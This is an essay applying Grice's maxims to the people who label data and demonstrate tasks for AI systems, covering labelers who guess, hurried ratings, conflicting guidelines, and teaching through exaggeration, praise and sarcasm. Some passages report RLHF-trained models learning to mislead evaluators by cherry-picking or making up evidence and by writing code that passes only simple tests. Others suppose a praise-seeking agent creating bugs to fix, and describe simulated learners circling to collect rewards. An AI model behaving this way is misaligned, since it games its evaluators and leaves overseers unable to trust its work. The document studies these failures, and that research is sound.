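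A complete lesson may not always narrow what children try. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, a later study with a similar design, cites evidence that a teacher's open-ended questions can convey information without discouraging children from exploring further.

The same inference could mislead a machine that learns from video. Suppose a man films himself washing glasses, says that his phone is ringing, and stops before he reaches the greasy pans. A pedagogic learner that accounts for the interruption leaves open whether the pans need washing. If the developer trims the last few seconds to tidy the clip, the lesson looks complete, and the learner will infer that the pans don't need washing.

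## What happens when a teacher cannot satisfy two maxims at once?

A labeler who can't judge two answers may still have to choose one, because some forms and employers don't let her skip. She then faces what Grice called a clash, because the developer needs an answer (Quantity) but she lacks the evidence to give one (Quality). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out that maxims often conflict in this way. The travelling companion in Grice's example dealt with the clash by giving a vague answer, "Somewhere in the South of France", which showed the hearer that he didn't know the town.

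A labeler with only two buttons can't give a vague answer when she doesn't know which response is better. She has to guess, which sacrifices Quality instead of Quantity, and her guess looks the same as an expert's judgement. A learner that treats every click as a sincere report will treat her ignorance as a mild preference. If people who guess tend to pick the longer or more confident response, it will also learn to favor length and confidence.

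### Ratings without evidence

Google buys ratings of its Gemini chatbot from GlobalLogic. According to Android Authority, labelers were previously supposed to skip any question for which they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or maths. In December 2024, Google stopped letting them skip questions that need specialist knowledge. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a niche cardiology question, which a labeler with no scientific background could previously have skipped.

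*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian report by Varsha Bansal, who interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. One told her that he gets several questions a day that he isn't qualified to handle, and that he had recently had to check answers about astrophysics and maths, of which he had "no knowledge". The new rule told labelers to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't know. Such a note works like the vague answer in Grice's example only if it reaches the learner, and a reward model that trains on pairs of answers doesn't use it.

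Google told the Guardian that these ratings help it measure how well its systems work and don't directly affect its models. If so, a guess about astrophysics would distort Google's view of Gemini without training Gemini to repeat the mistake.

The problem extends beyond one contractor. The Communications Workers of America and its partner TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, and 87% said they regularly receive tasks for which they lack adequate training. The union campaigns for better conditions, and dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to respond.

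Some labelers have no opinion to report, however much they know. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of research into non-attitudes, which are survey answers from people who hold no real view. People give such answers partly to be cooperative and partly to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey dramatically changes the pattern of answers.

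Ghafouri and colleagues found likely non-attitudes in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. One labeler gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 to the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, and classified 25 of them as non-attitudes. Some of these labelers may not have been paying attention, though the researchers say that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks.

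### Too little time to check

Speed can also conflict with care. A labeler who has three minutes to check a drug dose may have to break either Manner, which calls for a reasonable pace, or Quality. But the two maxims clash only if the developer's purpose calls for speed. If she hurries because she is paid per item, she is trading accuracy for money, and no second maxim requires her to hurry.

Employers blur that distinction when they set a deadline and tie pay to it. One GlobalLogic worker told Bansal that her time for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, and in that time she had to read, check and rate answers of about 500 words each. Another, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, first heard that quality mattered more than quantity, but two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". Bianet describes a communications expert, identified as Victoria, whose client cut the time for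 each task. She then earned nothing for work that overran. In the survey by the Communications Workers of America, more than half of those who receive an estimated time for each task said it is often too short for accurate work.

These complaints go back at least to Bard, Gemini's predecessor. Fortune (2023) reported that workers faced deadlines as short as three minutes, and that workers without specific expertise were given questions about medication doses and state laws. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes a guideline for the workers: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One training example was about the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

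Under that guideline, a labeler who gives an opinion based on a quick web search breaks no maxim, because she has enough evidence for what the developer asked her to do. The mistake comes later, if the learner treats her opinion as a verified fact about lisinopril.

Pay can discourage checking even without a deadline. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a study of reward model quality, paid labelers $0.05 an item and expected each item to take 20 seconds, which comes to $9 an hour. A labeler who spent a minute on each item would have earned $3 an hour.

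Showing how much haste reduces accuracy is harder. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked annotations that contained planted errors and were presented as an AI system's suggestions. They corrected 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the annotation rules to recognise. People who took longer were more accurate, although they also "corrected" more annotations that were already right. Careful people may be both slower and more accurate, so this doesn't prove that a longer deadline would have helped the others.

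A labeler who works fast can also work well. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), labelers compared 60 pairs of stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds a pair. Leaving out one unusually fast labeler changed the results by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, whereas leaving out some of the others changed them by up to 4.1. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes checking whether changes in a labeler's state during the work distort her ratings, but presents such distortion only as a possibility.

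### Instructions that conflict

Developers often ask labelers to reward answers that are both helpful and harmless, but sometimes no answer is both. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this conflict among the common sources of error in preference data. Suppose a user asks how many sleeping pills are dangerous. Answer A gives a figure, and answer B suggests calling a doctor instead. The labeler may understand both answers and still not know which one the developer wants.

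The labeler's instructions conflict with each other, but this isn't strictly a clash of maxims, because she has adequate evidence and can say what she believes. It resembles one because she can't fully satisfy the request, and her click doesn't show which part she gave up. The labelers in *Elephant in the Room* had to judge harmlessness and helpfulness together, and compared accuracy only if the two answers were about equal on both.

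Suppose half the labelers put helpfulness first and choose answer A, while the other half put safety first and choose answer B. The Bradley-Terry model gives a reward gap of 0, the same as if every labeler thought the answers equally good, although none of them do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends specific guidelines and separate labels for each rule. If the developer asked about helpfulness and safety separately, 95% of labelers might say that A is more helpful and 95% that B is safer. The learner would then have two reward gaps of 2.94 in opposite directions, and the developer, not the labelers, would have to decide how much each should count.

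Even a single criterion can be ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one labeler may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Each may apply her own meaning consistently, so asking the same labeler the same question twice wouldn't reveal the disagreement.

Instructions also change during a project. A GlobalLogic worker told the Guardian that guidelines changed too fast to apply consistently. Another, Rachael Sawyer, said that from February 2025 the rules allowed Gemini to repeat a racial slur if the user had used it first, which they had previously forbidden. (Google says its policy on hate speech hasn't changed.) If a developer pooled ratings from before and after such a change, the data would contain conflicting ratings of the same answer, even though each labeler had followed the rules at the time. Bianet reported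 that Victoria's team leaders rarely answered requests to clarify the guidelines.

GlobalLogic also holds meetings for labelers whose ratings differ. One worker in the report that Casilli reproduces said the more domineering labeler would bully the other into changing their rating. The learner then receives two matching ratings, with no sign that one labeler had doubts.

### Demonstrators who clash, and those who economise

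Demonstrators can face a clash too. Suppose a man has to film himself ironing everything in a basket, and he finds a silk shirt he doesn't know how to iron. If he irons it anyway, he shows a method he has no reason to think is right, which breaks the maxim of Quality. If he leaves it in the basket, he doesn't show the whole task, which breaks Quantity. A learner that sees him leave it may conclude that silk shirts don't need ironing, while a viewer who knew he had never owned a silk shirt would more likely conclude that he didn't know how to iron it.

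Often, though, a demonstrator could satisfy every maxim at his own expense. The Spinoff's *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (2025) is a first-person account by a worker who wrote questions about images and an ideal chatbot answer to each. The clock started when the task opened, and finding a suitable image took up much of the time. Workers who ran out of time could lose pay for hours of work, and those who rushed got bad scores from reviewers. Some therefore looked for images beforehand, without pay.

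The worker's supervisor said that the answers were good but that managers disapproved of how long they took. Later, a project might pay $25 an hour for a set number of minutes and about $14 after that. On many projects, the worker had to accept the lower rate, prepare without pay or submit poor work. No maxim required the poor work, so the conflict is between teaching well and earning a living rather than between two maxims. A literal learner can't distinguish these conflicts and treats a hurried answer as the worker's ideal.

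The walk past the grass shows how a learner should allow for cost. Suppose the grass is wet, the pavement is quicker, and the person is late. Even if she may walk on the grass, she takes the pavement 90% of the time. If she may not, she always takes it. With even priors, the learner that sees her on the pavement should give "permitted" a probability of

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.47.$$

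Her walk provides almost no evidence. The literal learner, which doesn't account for her hurry, assigns a probability of 1/3, and the pedagogic learner assigns 0. Repeated walks increase the literal learner's error. After three, it assigns 1/9, but the correct probability is still 0.42.

### What labelers fall back on

People who can't tell which answer is right usually go by something they can judge, such as a confident tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave chatbots hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority, and asked online workers to mark factual errors. The researchers also checked about 300 of the answers themselves.

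| Tone of the answers | Workers found a factual error in | Researchers found one in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers got the order exactly backwards. They reported the fewest errors in the confident answers, which contained the most. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. The instructions told workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they evidently didn't do this enough. The researchers judged for themselves what counted as an error and checked only part of the data, so the order is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

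Length is a more ambiguous cue. Hosking and colleagues found that people preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), labelers preferred the higher-quality text 66.9% of the time, and about two thirds of their advantage over chance was linked to length. But the better texts were also usually longer, so *JudgmentBench* cautions that this need not be a bias. A labeler who knows that careful answers tend to be long, but can't check the content, is still trying to help when she chooses the longer answer, and she does better than she would by guessing. The cue stops working once the developer trains a model to write long answers regardless of quality.

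Presentation can also decide between answers of similar accuracy. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants who judged comments sentence by sentence agreed with a person's and an AI system's about equally often. When they judged each set as a whole, 43.9% preferred the AI system's comments, 23.4% preferred the person's, and 32.7% had no preference. The study attributes the difference to style and structure. The result shows that style affects overall verdicts even among people who could judge the details.

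Wording can change how harmful people judge a request to be, even when the meaning stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues compared people's harmfulness scores for requests that differed only in phrasing, and 16.7% of the paired scores were more than 30 points apart on a 100-point scale. One labeler scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and an equivalent request in different technical language at 0.

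The evidence that labelers favour answers that agree with their own views is less direct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Sharma and colleagues for the claim that people approve flawed answers that flatter them or echo their opinions. In a related finding from *Bias in the Loop*, people who viewed AI favourably left more of the planted errors uncorrected.

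### Models that learn to suit hurried judges

Wen and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a model on human approval and people then have to judge its answers quickly. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. The question concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the model argued for one of the answers. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

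For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model on a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, and another on a reward model built from judgements of arguments like those in the task. Neither became much more accurate, but evaluators approved their answers 9.4 and 6.0 percentage points more often, respectively. The evaluators' error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2% with the first model, and from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance, with the second. The models had learned to cherry-pick evidence or make it up.

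The students usually tested a program with a few simple inputs, 2.4 on average. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. It learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones, and the students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The experiment shows that a shortcut that works fairly well for labelers before training can fail them afterwards. It doesn't show how much of the error came from haste, because it compared models instead of deadlines. The models were also small by current standards.

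### How a learner misreads a guess

Suppose 100 labelers compare two answers about a drug dose. Answer A is correct, and the 40 labelers who can tell choose it. The other 60 guess. If their guesses split evenly, A gets 70% of the votes, which gives a reward gap of ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. The learner is trained on only a mild preference for A, even though every labeler who knew the subject chose it.

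Suppose B is longer, and 80% of the guessers choose it for that reason. A receives 40 + 12 = 52 votes, and the gap shrinks to just 0.08. If A were the longer answer instead, it would receive 88 votes and the gap would be 1.99, even though the labelers know the same amount in both cases. If more than five in six guessers choose B, the reward model learns to score the wrong dose higher.

Labelers who guess at random affect the arithmetic in the same way as labelers who click without reading. But failing to read does equal damage on every question, while ignorance does most of its damage on the hard ones. Suppose 95% of the same labelers can spot a spelling mistake and the rest guess. The correctly spelled answer then gets 97.5% of the votes, which produces a reward gap of 3.66. A spelling mistake therefore lowers the learned reward far more than a wrong dose does. Correcting one spelling mistake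 while introducing four wrong doses would raise the chatbot's total reward, because the four wrong doses, at about 0.85 each, would lower it by only 3.39.

### Letting the labeler show that she is guessing

A hearer who followed Grice would ask why someone who was trying to help gave a poorly supported rating. If he knew that the labeler had three minutes and no medical training, he would infer that she didn't know the answer. To draw the same conclusion, the learner needs that background or some sign from the labeler that she didn't know.

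A confidence rating is the most direct sign that a labeler is guessing. Suppose the 40 informed labelers say they are 100% sure of A, and the 60 others say 50%. The ratings remove the bias towards length, because labelers who are guessing can say so instead of picking the longer answer. But if the developer averages the ratings, A still scores 70% and the gap is still 0.85. The learner must instead treat a rating of 50% as no evidence about the answers and rely on the 40 people who knew.

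Labelers also need a reason to rate their confidence honestly. Wen and colleagues offered five confidence levels, from 0% to 100%, and deliberately discouraged people from choosing 50%. In the programming task, labelers who claimed full confidence earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong. Those who claimed partial confidence earned $4 or $2, and those who said they were unsure earned $2. A labeler with no idea whether the program worked would earn $5 on average by claiming to be certain, instead of $2 for admitting uncertainty. Wen and colleagues warn readers not to treat these ratings as true probabilities.

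A different payment rule would reward honesty. Suppose *c* is the probability that the student gave to whatever turned out to be true, and she earns

$$\$9 \times \left(1 - (1-c)^2\right).$$

If she has no idea and says 50%, she earns $6.75 either way. If she claims certainty, she earns $9 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of $4.50. The developer has to know the right answer to work out her pay, so the rule works for test questions but not for matters of taste.

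Written reasons can reveal ignorance too. The labelers in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) explained their decisions, and some used phrases such as "it's not clear" when a text was ambiguous. A reason can also show what a labeler based her choice on. "The second answer exceeds the maximum dose" is evidence about the medicine, while "the first answer is more thorough" may be evidence only about length. But writing reasons takes time, which labelers often lack, and a labeler can invent a plausible reason for a guess.

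Developers could instead record how people read. de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, tracked labelers' mouse movements while they compared two answers. Labelers reread an answer in about half the trials, usually the one they went on to choose. They agreed with each other more when they reread and less when they took a long time to read. *Bias in the Loop* found that slower people were more accurate, but both findings could hold, because a careful person may take longer over everything, while an unusually long time on one item may mean that the item is hard. A learner would therefore have to compare each labeler's time on an item with her usual pace.

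Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking labelers the same question twice, which would catch some guesses. A labeler who tosses a coin would contradict herself half the time, but one who always picks the longer answer would pass the test without knowing anything about the subject. In one of their datasets, the more consistent half of labelers rated requests about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

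All of these methods work best when the labeler knows she is guessing. After the training in Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators more often called wrong answers correct with high confidence. Someone taken in by a fluent argument thinks she has adequate evidence, so she feels no clash between maxims and has no doubt to report.

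## What happens when a teacher openly breaks a maxim to make a point?

Teachers of AI systems can flout a maxim, or do something similar, with an exaggerated movement, a generous reward or a sarcastic comment. A learner that takes a flout at face value misses the teacher's point and sometimes learns the opposite.

### A foot on the grass

Suppose a teacher wants to show that walking on the grass is forbidden. She puts one foot on the lawn, snatches it back as if the grass were hot, and walks on the pavement instead. A person watching would understand that he should keep off the grass.

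A learner that knows only "crossed" and "did not cross" cannot record this. If it counts any step on the grass as crossing, it becomes certain that the grass is permitted, as it did when a saboteur crossed. If it goes by where she ended up, it records "did not cross". The literal learner then misses her warning and gives "permitted" a probability of 1/3, as it would if she had walked straight past.

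A third description, "stepped on and recoiled", would preserve the warning. Suppose teachers recoil like this on half of their walks past forbidden grass, and that 2% of walks past permitted grass look the same by accident, perhaps because of a wasp. With even priors, the probability that the grass is permitted falls to

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.50} \approx 0.04.$$

The literal learner would need five ordinary walks on the pavement to become that sure, so the teacher has a good reason to behave oddly, as long as the learner can record what she did.

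When a teacher breaks a maxim openly, the learner is right to assume that she is cooperating, whereas with a quiet violator that assumption is the mistake. If the learner trusted this teacher less, or dismissed her walk as a blunder, it would lose the clearest lesson it had. It goes wrong by assuming that a cooperative teacher also follows the maxims in what she visibly does, so it treats her step on the grass as an ordinary step.

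### Demonstrators who exaggerate

People behave less efficiently when they are teaching. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cook who makes sure a beginner sees her wash her hands thoroughly after touching raw chicken. The paper reports two experiments on the difference between doing a task and showing someone how to do it. Milli and Dragan later reanalysed the coloured-tile demonstrations from the second experiment.

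In the first experiment, 59 people moved to one of three goals on a grid. Some only had to get there, while others had to show a partner which goal was the right one. For two of the goals, one route ruled out the alternatives earlier than another of the same length. The teachers took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the others. They also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, though the researchers' model hadn't predicted this.

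In the coloured-tile experiment, people who were only playing took efficient routes. Those teaching wandered through several safe colours and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. On average, teachers revisited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for players. Other differences were smaller. After reaching their first coloured tile, teachers made 87% of their moves on coloured tiles, compared with 82% for players.

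Looping makes sense if each pass counts as new evidence. Suppose a learner thinks that people step on an orange tile half the time if orange is safe and a tenth of the time if it is dangerous. Each step then multiplies the odds that orange is safe by five. If the learner starts at even odds, the probability that orange is safe rises to 0.83 after one step, 0.96 after two and 0.99 after three.

Moving onto a safe tile carried no penalty in that experiment, so detours lost no points, and the two groups won about the same number. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, tested whether people would also give up points to teach. Players lost one point for every step and ten for a dangerous tile, but green tiles sometimes carried them over the danger. People who were teaching were willing to make extra jumps, including risky ones, to show how well the green tiles worked.

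These detours resemble flouting the maxim of Manner. Someone who circles among the tiles when the goal is close has not been brief, and a watcher who thinks she is cooperating will look for a reason. Bohn and Frank, in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, argue that this kind of reasoning applies in principle to actions as well as words. There are at least two other interpretations of the detours. The participants were trying to teach, so a route that showed every safe colour may have been no longer than it needed to be. They may also have faced a clash between maxims, since they couldn't both show everything (Quantity) and be brief (Manner).

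The teacher who recoils from the grass is a clearer case of flouting, because her message depends on the watcher noticing that something is wrong with the walk. Someone who walks over orange tiles can teach a learner that doesn't detect anything odd. Ho and colleagues confirmed this with a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. Although the algorithm assumed that its demonstrators were simply doing the task, it learned the true rewards better from people who were teaching.

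Human watchers also benefit more from what the teacher does than from knowing that she is teaching. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues showed people the recorded routes and asked which colours were safe. Seeing a route by someone who had been teaching multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5, while being told that the person was trying to communicate multiplied them by only 1.14. For the green tiles, a teacher's route more than doubled the odds, and telling the watchers about her intention made no detectable difference.

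A literal learner can gain from exaggeration when what the action literally suggests is true. A teacher who walks on orange suggests that orange is safe, and doing it three times suggests this more strongly. A teacher who steps on forbidden grass falsely suggests that the grass is allowed, so the learner has to understand the teacher's recoil before it can learn anything useful.

### How surprise carries a message

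Stepping in and out of a forbidden place closely resembles a move in a laboratory game. In *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication*, Buidze, Sommer and colleagues (2025) had pairs of players move tokens on a board without speaking. Both players knew the sender's target, but only the sender knew the receiver's. The sender had to reach her own target by a route that also revealed the receiver's. If the receiver then found his target, both players earned ten points minus the number of steps the sender had taken, so every detour reduced their reward.

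The most common solution was to step off the direct route into the receiver's square and back out. Senders did this in 64% of messages in one sample and 55% in the other, and receivers understood it 87% and 88% of the time. When the sender saved steps by passing through the square on a natural route, receivers found it only 42% and 29% of the time.

Buidze and colleagues explain these results with a model in which people expect a moving object to keep going straight. A turn to either side is less likely, and a reversal is least likely. The less likely a move is, the more it surprises the receiver. One common measure of surprise is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of the move. If the probabilities are 0.80 for going straight, 0.08 for each side and 0.04 for going back, the surprise is 0.3, 3.6 and 4.6 bits. The sender uses surprising moves to mark the receiver's square, then takes the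 shortest route to her own. Receivers' pupils widened more at steps the model rated as more surprising.

But surprise only draws attention to a place. In the game, stepping into a square and out again means "this is your target", while the same movement at the edge of a lawn can mean "keep off". The receivers could work out the meaning because they knew the rules of the game and knew that every route contained a message. A learner watching someone cross a garden may not know of any such rules, or that the route contains a message at all.

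### Praise that a learner can collect

A reward can also communicate something beyond its own value. A dog owner who gives a biscuit may want the dog to work for biscuits, or may want to tell it that it has just done the right thing. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tests which of these people intend, and *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) gives a longer account with further experiments.

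Participants trained virtual dogs on a three-by-three grid. Each dog started at the bottom left and had to reach a house at the top right. A path ran up the left side and along the top, and the other four squares were a garden the dog had to avoid. After each step, the participant chose a response on a scale from a mild shock (−1), through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats (+1).

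Suppose an owner praises every correct step (+0.5), scolds every step in the garden (−0.5), and gives a treat when the dog enters the house (+1). A dog that goes straight home collects 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. But it could also go up twice and right once, then down through the garden and left, back to where it started. That circuit earns four praises and two scoldings, a net gain of 1, and the dog can repeat it indefinitely. The dog will learn the way home if it takes the praise as a comment on its steps, but if it wants to collect as much as possible, it will learn to keep circling.

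In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 dogs take a single step, which covered every possible move. The average participant's responses gave the circuit a profit of 1.20. The researchers also asked participants which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would accept, and by their own answers, 36 of the 39 had made at least one circuit worthwhile. About two fifths praised correct steps and punished wrong ones, as in the example. Another two fifths approved of any step along the path, even away from the house, so a dog could have earned praise by pacing up and down. Only one participant's responses fitted a dog that collects rewards.

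The form of the reward hardly mattered, so people apparently used even physical rewards as comments. Ho and colleagues gave half of 80 new participants only physical responses to choose from, ranging from a shock to a biscuit, and the other half only verbal ones, ranging from harsh scolding to strong praise. Profitable circuits appeared in the responses of 36 of the 40 people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second.

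An owner might praise generously at first and plan to stop once the dog has learned. To test this, the researchers programmed a dog to improve over several days regardless of what the participant did, and then to walk the circuit. After two perfect days, the circuit still earned the dog an average net reward of 0.67, and the net reward was positive with 24 of 37 participants. After seven perfect days, the average was 0.19, which wasn't significantly different from zero. So participants reduced their praise, but slowly, and they were still praising correct steps at the end.

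In the last set of experiments, the learners responded to the feedback. Ho and colleagues ran three versions with 180 people each, two with a virtual dog and one with a virtual child. Some of the learning algorithms treated feedback as evidence about which actions were correct, as Loftin and colleagues' learners did, and others tried to maximise it. Nearly all the learners learned to stay on the path, but participants taught the whole task much more successfully to the algorithms that treated feedback as evidence. The algorithms that tried to maximise feedback tended to stay outside the house collecting praise.

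Participants gave the reward-collecting learners no less praise for steps along the way, even when those learners kept exploiting it. A simulated teacher that rewarded only entering the house, and punished steps backwards or into the garden, succeeded with every algorithm, so the task itself was teachable. The learners failed because they treated feedback as incentives when people meant it as comments. The participants knew that the dogs and the child weren't real, so the experiments don't show how long a parent or dog owner would go on rewarding the wrong behaviour.

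Praise like this is only loosely a flout. "Good dog" is a sincere remark about a good step. It looks like a broken maxim only if the learner takes it as a reward for the step, in which case the teacher has given far too much. But the learner makes the same sort of mistake as with the foot on the grass, because it trusts a cooperative teacher and takes her act at face value.

A labeler who compares two finished answers can't create a rewarding loop of this kind. Ho and colleagues point out that when a task consists of a single choice, feedback leads to the same behaviour whether it is treated as a reward or as a comment. The danger arises when people respond to each step of a longer task. Suppose a supervisor praises a software agent every time it fixes a bug. An agent that seeks praise could get more of it by introducing new bugs to fix, though the supervisor meant only that each repair was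 correct.

### Sarcasm in written feedback

A labeler who can write comments can flout a maxim in words. Suppose she asks a chatbot how to boil an egg, receives a long essay, and writes "Wonderful, just what I needed before breakfast." She is openly breaking the maxim of Quality and expects the reader to see that she means the opposite. Grice's example is a man who says "He's a fine friend" about someone who has betrayed him. A learner that counts "wonderful" as praise will learn to give longer answers to questions like hers.

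Even a little sarcasm can make a word of praise useless, because labelers are sarcastic about bad answers. Suppose they comment on 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. They write "wonderful" sincerely about 40 of the good answers and sarcastically about 10 of the bad ones. The word then appears on half of the good answers and half of the bad ones, so it gives no evidence about which is which, even though it is sincere 80% of the time. If labelers used it sarcastically about more than half of the bad answers, it would be evidence that an answer is bad.

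Grice's listeners recognise the irony because they already know about the betrayal. The learner would have to know that the answer was bad to recognise the sarcasm, but the quality of the answer is what it is trying to learn. It may have other clues, such as the mention of breakfast or a low rating from the same labeler or from others who read the same essay. A learner that keeps only the praise words from each comment discards these clues.

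Hyperbole does less harm, because the surface meaning usually points in the right direction. Suppose a learner scores comments from −1 to 1. Four labelers call an answer slightly dull, which scores −0.2 each, and a fifth calls it the worst thing anyone has ever written, which scores −1. The average is −0.36, almost twice as bad as any of them probably thinks the answer is. The fifth labeler expects a reader to discount her exaggeration, but the learner scores her comment at face value. She isn't trying to gain influence, as a strategic labeler would be.

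A labeler who can only click on one of two answers can't show that she is being sarcastic. If she thinks both are terrible and chooses the more absurd one as a joke, her choice looks like any other. It has the same effect as a saboteur's, although she meant to make a fair point about both answers.

### When clumsiness looks like a message

A learner that looks for hidden meanings can also find them where there are none. Suppose a man films himself washing dishes, loses track, and rinses the same plate twice. A learner that assumes he chose every movement to teach something may conclude that plates need two rinses.

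How much a learner should read into an odd act depends on how many people are really teaching. Suppose only one walker in a hundred is, and everyone else steps on the grass and off again by accident on 2% of walks, whether or not it is permitted. The teacher still recoils deliberately on half of her walks past forbidden grass. The chance of seeing a recoil at forbidden grass is then 0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0248, and the probability that the grass is permitted should fall only to

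$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.0248} \approx 0.45.$$

A learner that believes everyone is teaching would put it at 0.04. The learner would be almost certain that the grass is forbidden, even though what it saw was probably a stumble.

People also tend to find a purpose in movements that seem to have none. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, found that people tend to see a movement as communication if it is repetitive and unlikely to serve any outside goal. According to research cited in *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors*, adults may also decide that the movement itself was the goal. A learner that reasoned this way might copy the second rinse for its own sake.

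Some failed actions may look especially like messages. In *Communicating through Acting* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), 30 students watched one-second videos of actions such as drinking from a mug and rated how communicative each one was. The actress made the same movement whether the object was in her hand, on the table within reach, or absent.

| Where the object was | Communicativeness (1 to 7) | Viewers who identified the action |
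|---|---|---|
| In her hand | 4.23 | 98% |
| On the table, untouched | 5.29 | 85% |
| Absent | 3.87 | 42% |

The action seemed most communicative when viewers could tell what it was for but the actress wasn't actually carrying it out. This helps explain why the recoil from the grass works, since the watcher sees both the lawn and a strange way of dealing with it. But a contractor who reaches for a mug and misses also shows a recognisable goal and a poor way of pursuing it. The actress made every gesture on purpose, so we can't tell from the students' ratings whether they would have mistaken a real miss for a message.

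Children seem to rely partly on whether the adult addresses them. *Communication in Action*, by Ho and colleagues, describes an experiment by Butler and Markman in which an adult tidying a table let a magnetic block touch some paperclips. She either dropped it and said "Oops!", placed it there deliberately without a word, or told the child, "Look, watch this," before placing it there. The children then played with similar blocks that weren't magnetic. Four-year-olds tried hardest to pick up paperclips with these blocks if the adult had told them to watch. Those who had seen the silent, deliberate act tried no harder than those who had seen the accident.

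Circumstances also help children explain an odd movement. In an experiment by Király and colleagues, which Ho and colleagues also discuss, infants watched an adult switch on a light with her head. When she got their attention first, more of them copied the head movement if her hands had been free than if she had been using them to hold a blanket around herself. Holding the blanket gave her an ordinary reason to use her head. A learner that saw only the adult's head and the light couldn't make that distinction, and might learn to use its head in either case.

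## Which failures of human teachers does Grice's list leave out?

Grice didn't claim his list was complete, and wrote that the ways of failing a maxim "include" his four. Teachers of AI systems also fail by accident, or in settings where nobody expects a maxim to hold, and linguists have since named both kinds of failure. Grice's theory is harder to apply to teachers who don't know what they prefer, don't know that they are teaching, or are addressing someone other than the learner.

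The number of possible failures also depends on the number of maxims, which is disputed. According to *Revising and extending Gricean maxims*, Grice later conceded that his maxims were less independent of one another than his layout suggested, and his successors have proposed systems with three principles, two or one. With a single principle, a clash between maxims would need a different description.

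### Failing without meaning to

The linguist Jenny Thomas's textbook *Meaning in Interaction* (1995) adds a failure called infringing. A speaker infringes a maxim when she fails it without intending to deceive anyone or hint at anything, perhaps because she has a poor command of the language or is nervous, drunk or ill. Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Violating maxims*, a page of course material, gives the example of someone who speaks weak French. Listeners who know this don't look for a hidden meaning in his odd phrasing.

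Suppose a demonstrator with a sprained wrist washes a pan with one hand. A learner that assumes every act is cooperative may conclude that this is the right technique, whereas a person who saw the bandage would disregard the use of only one hand. The course page also retells a scene from a short story in which a husband tells visiting neighbours that his wife speaks little English, so they shouldn't think she was rude for not talking. A developer could similarly warn a learner by recording that a demonstrator was injured or that a labeler was working in her second language.

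Grice noticed unintended failures but left them off his list. In one of his examples, a man answers a question, then volunteers that his answer is certain and explains all his evidence. A listener who thinks he is rambling by accident may begin to doubt that he is as certain as he says, while one who thinks the extra detail is deliberate will conclude that the matter is controversial. A listener can therefore learn something from an accidental failure, even though the speaker didn't mean to convey it.

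### Is an honest error an infringement?

Suppose three labelers each choose the wrong answer to a medical question. The first meant to click on the right answer, but her finger slipped. The second misread "hypertension" as "hypotension". The third checked two reputable websites, and both were out of date.

The third labeler broke no maxim, because she believed her answer and had adequate evidence for it. Her label was still wrong, so a learner can learn an error even from a teacher who observes every maxim.

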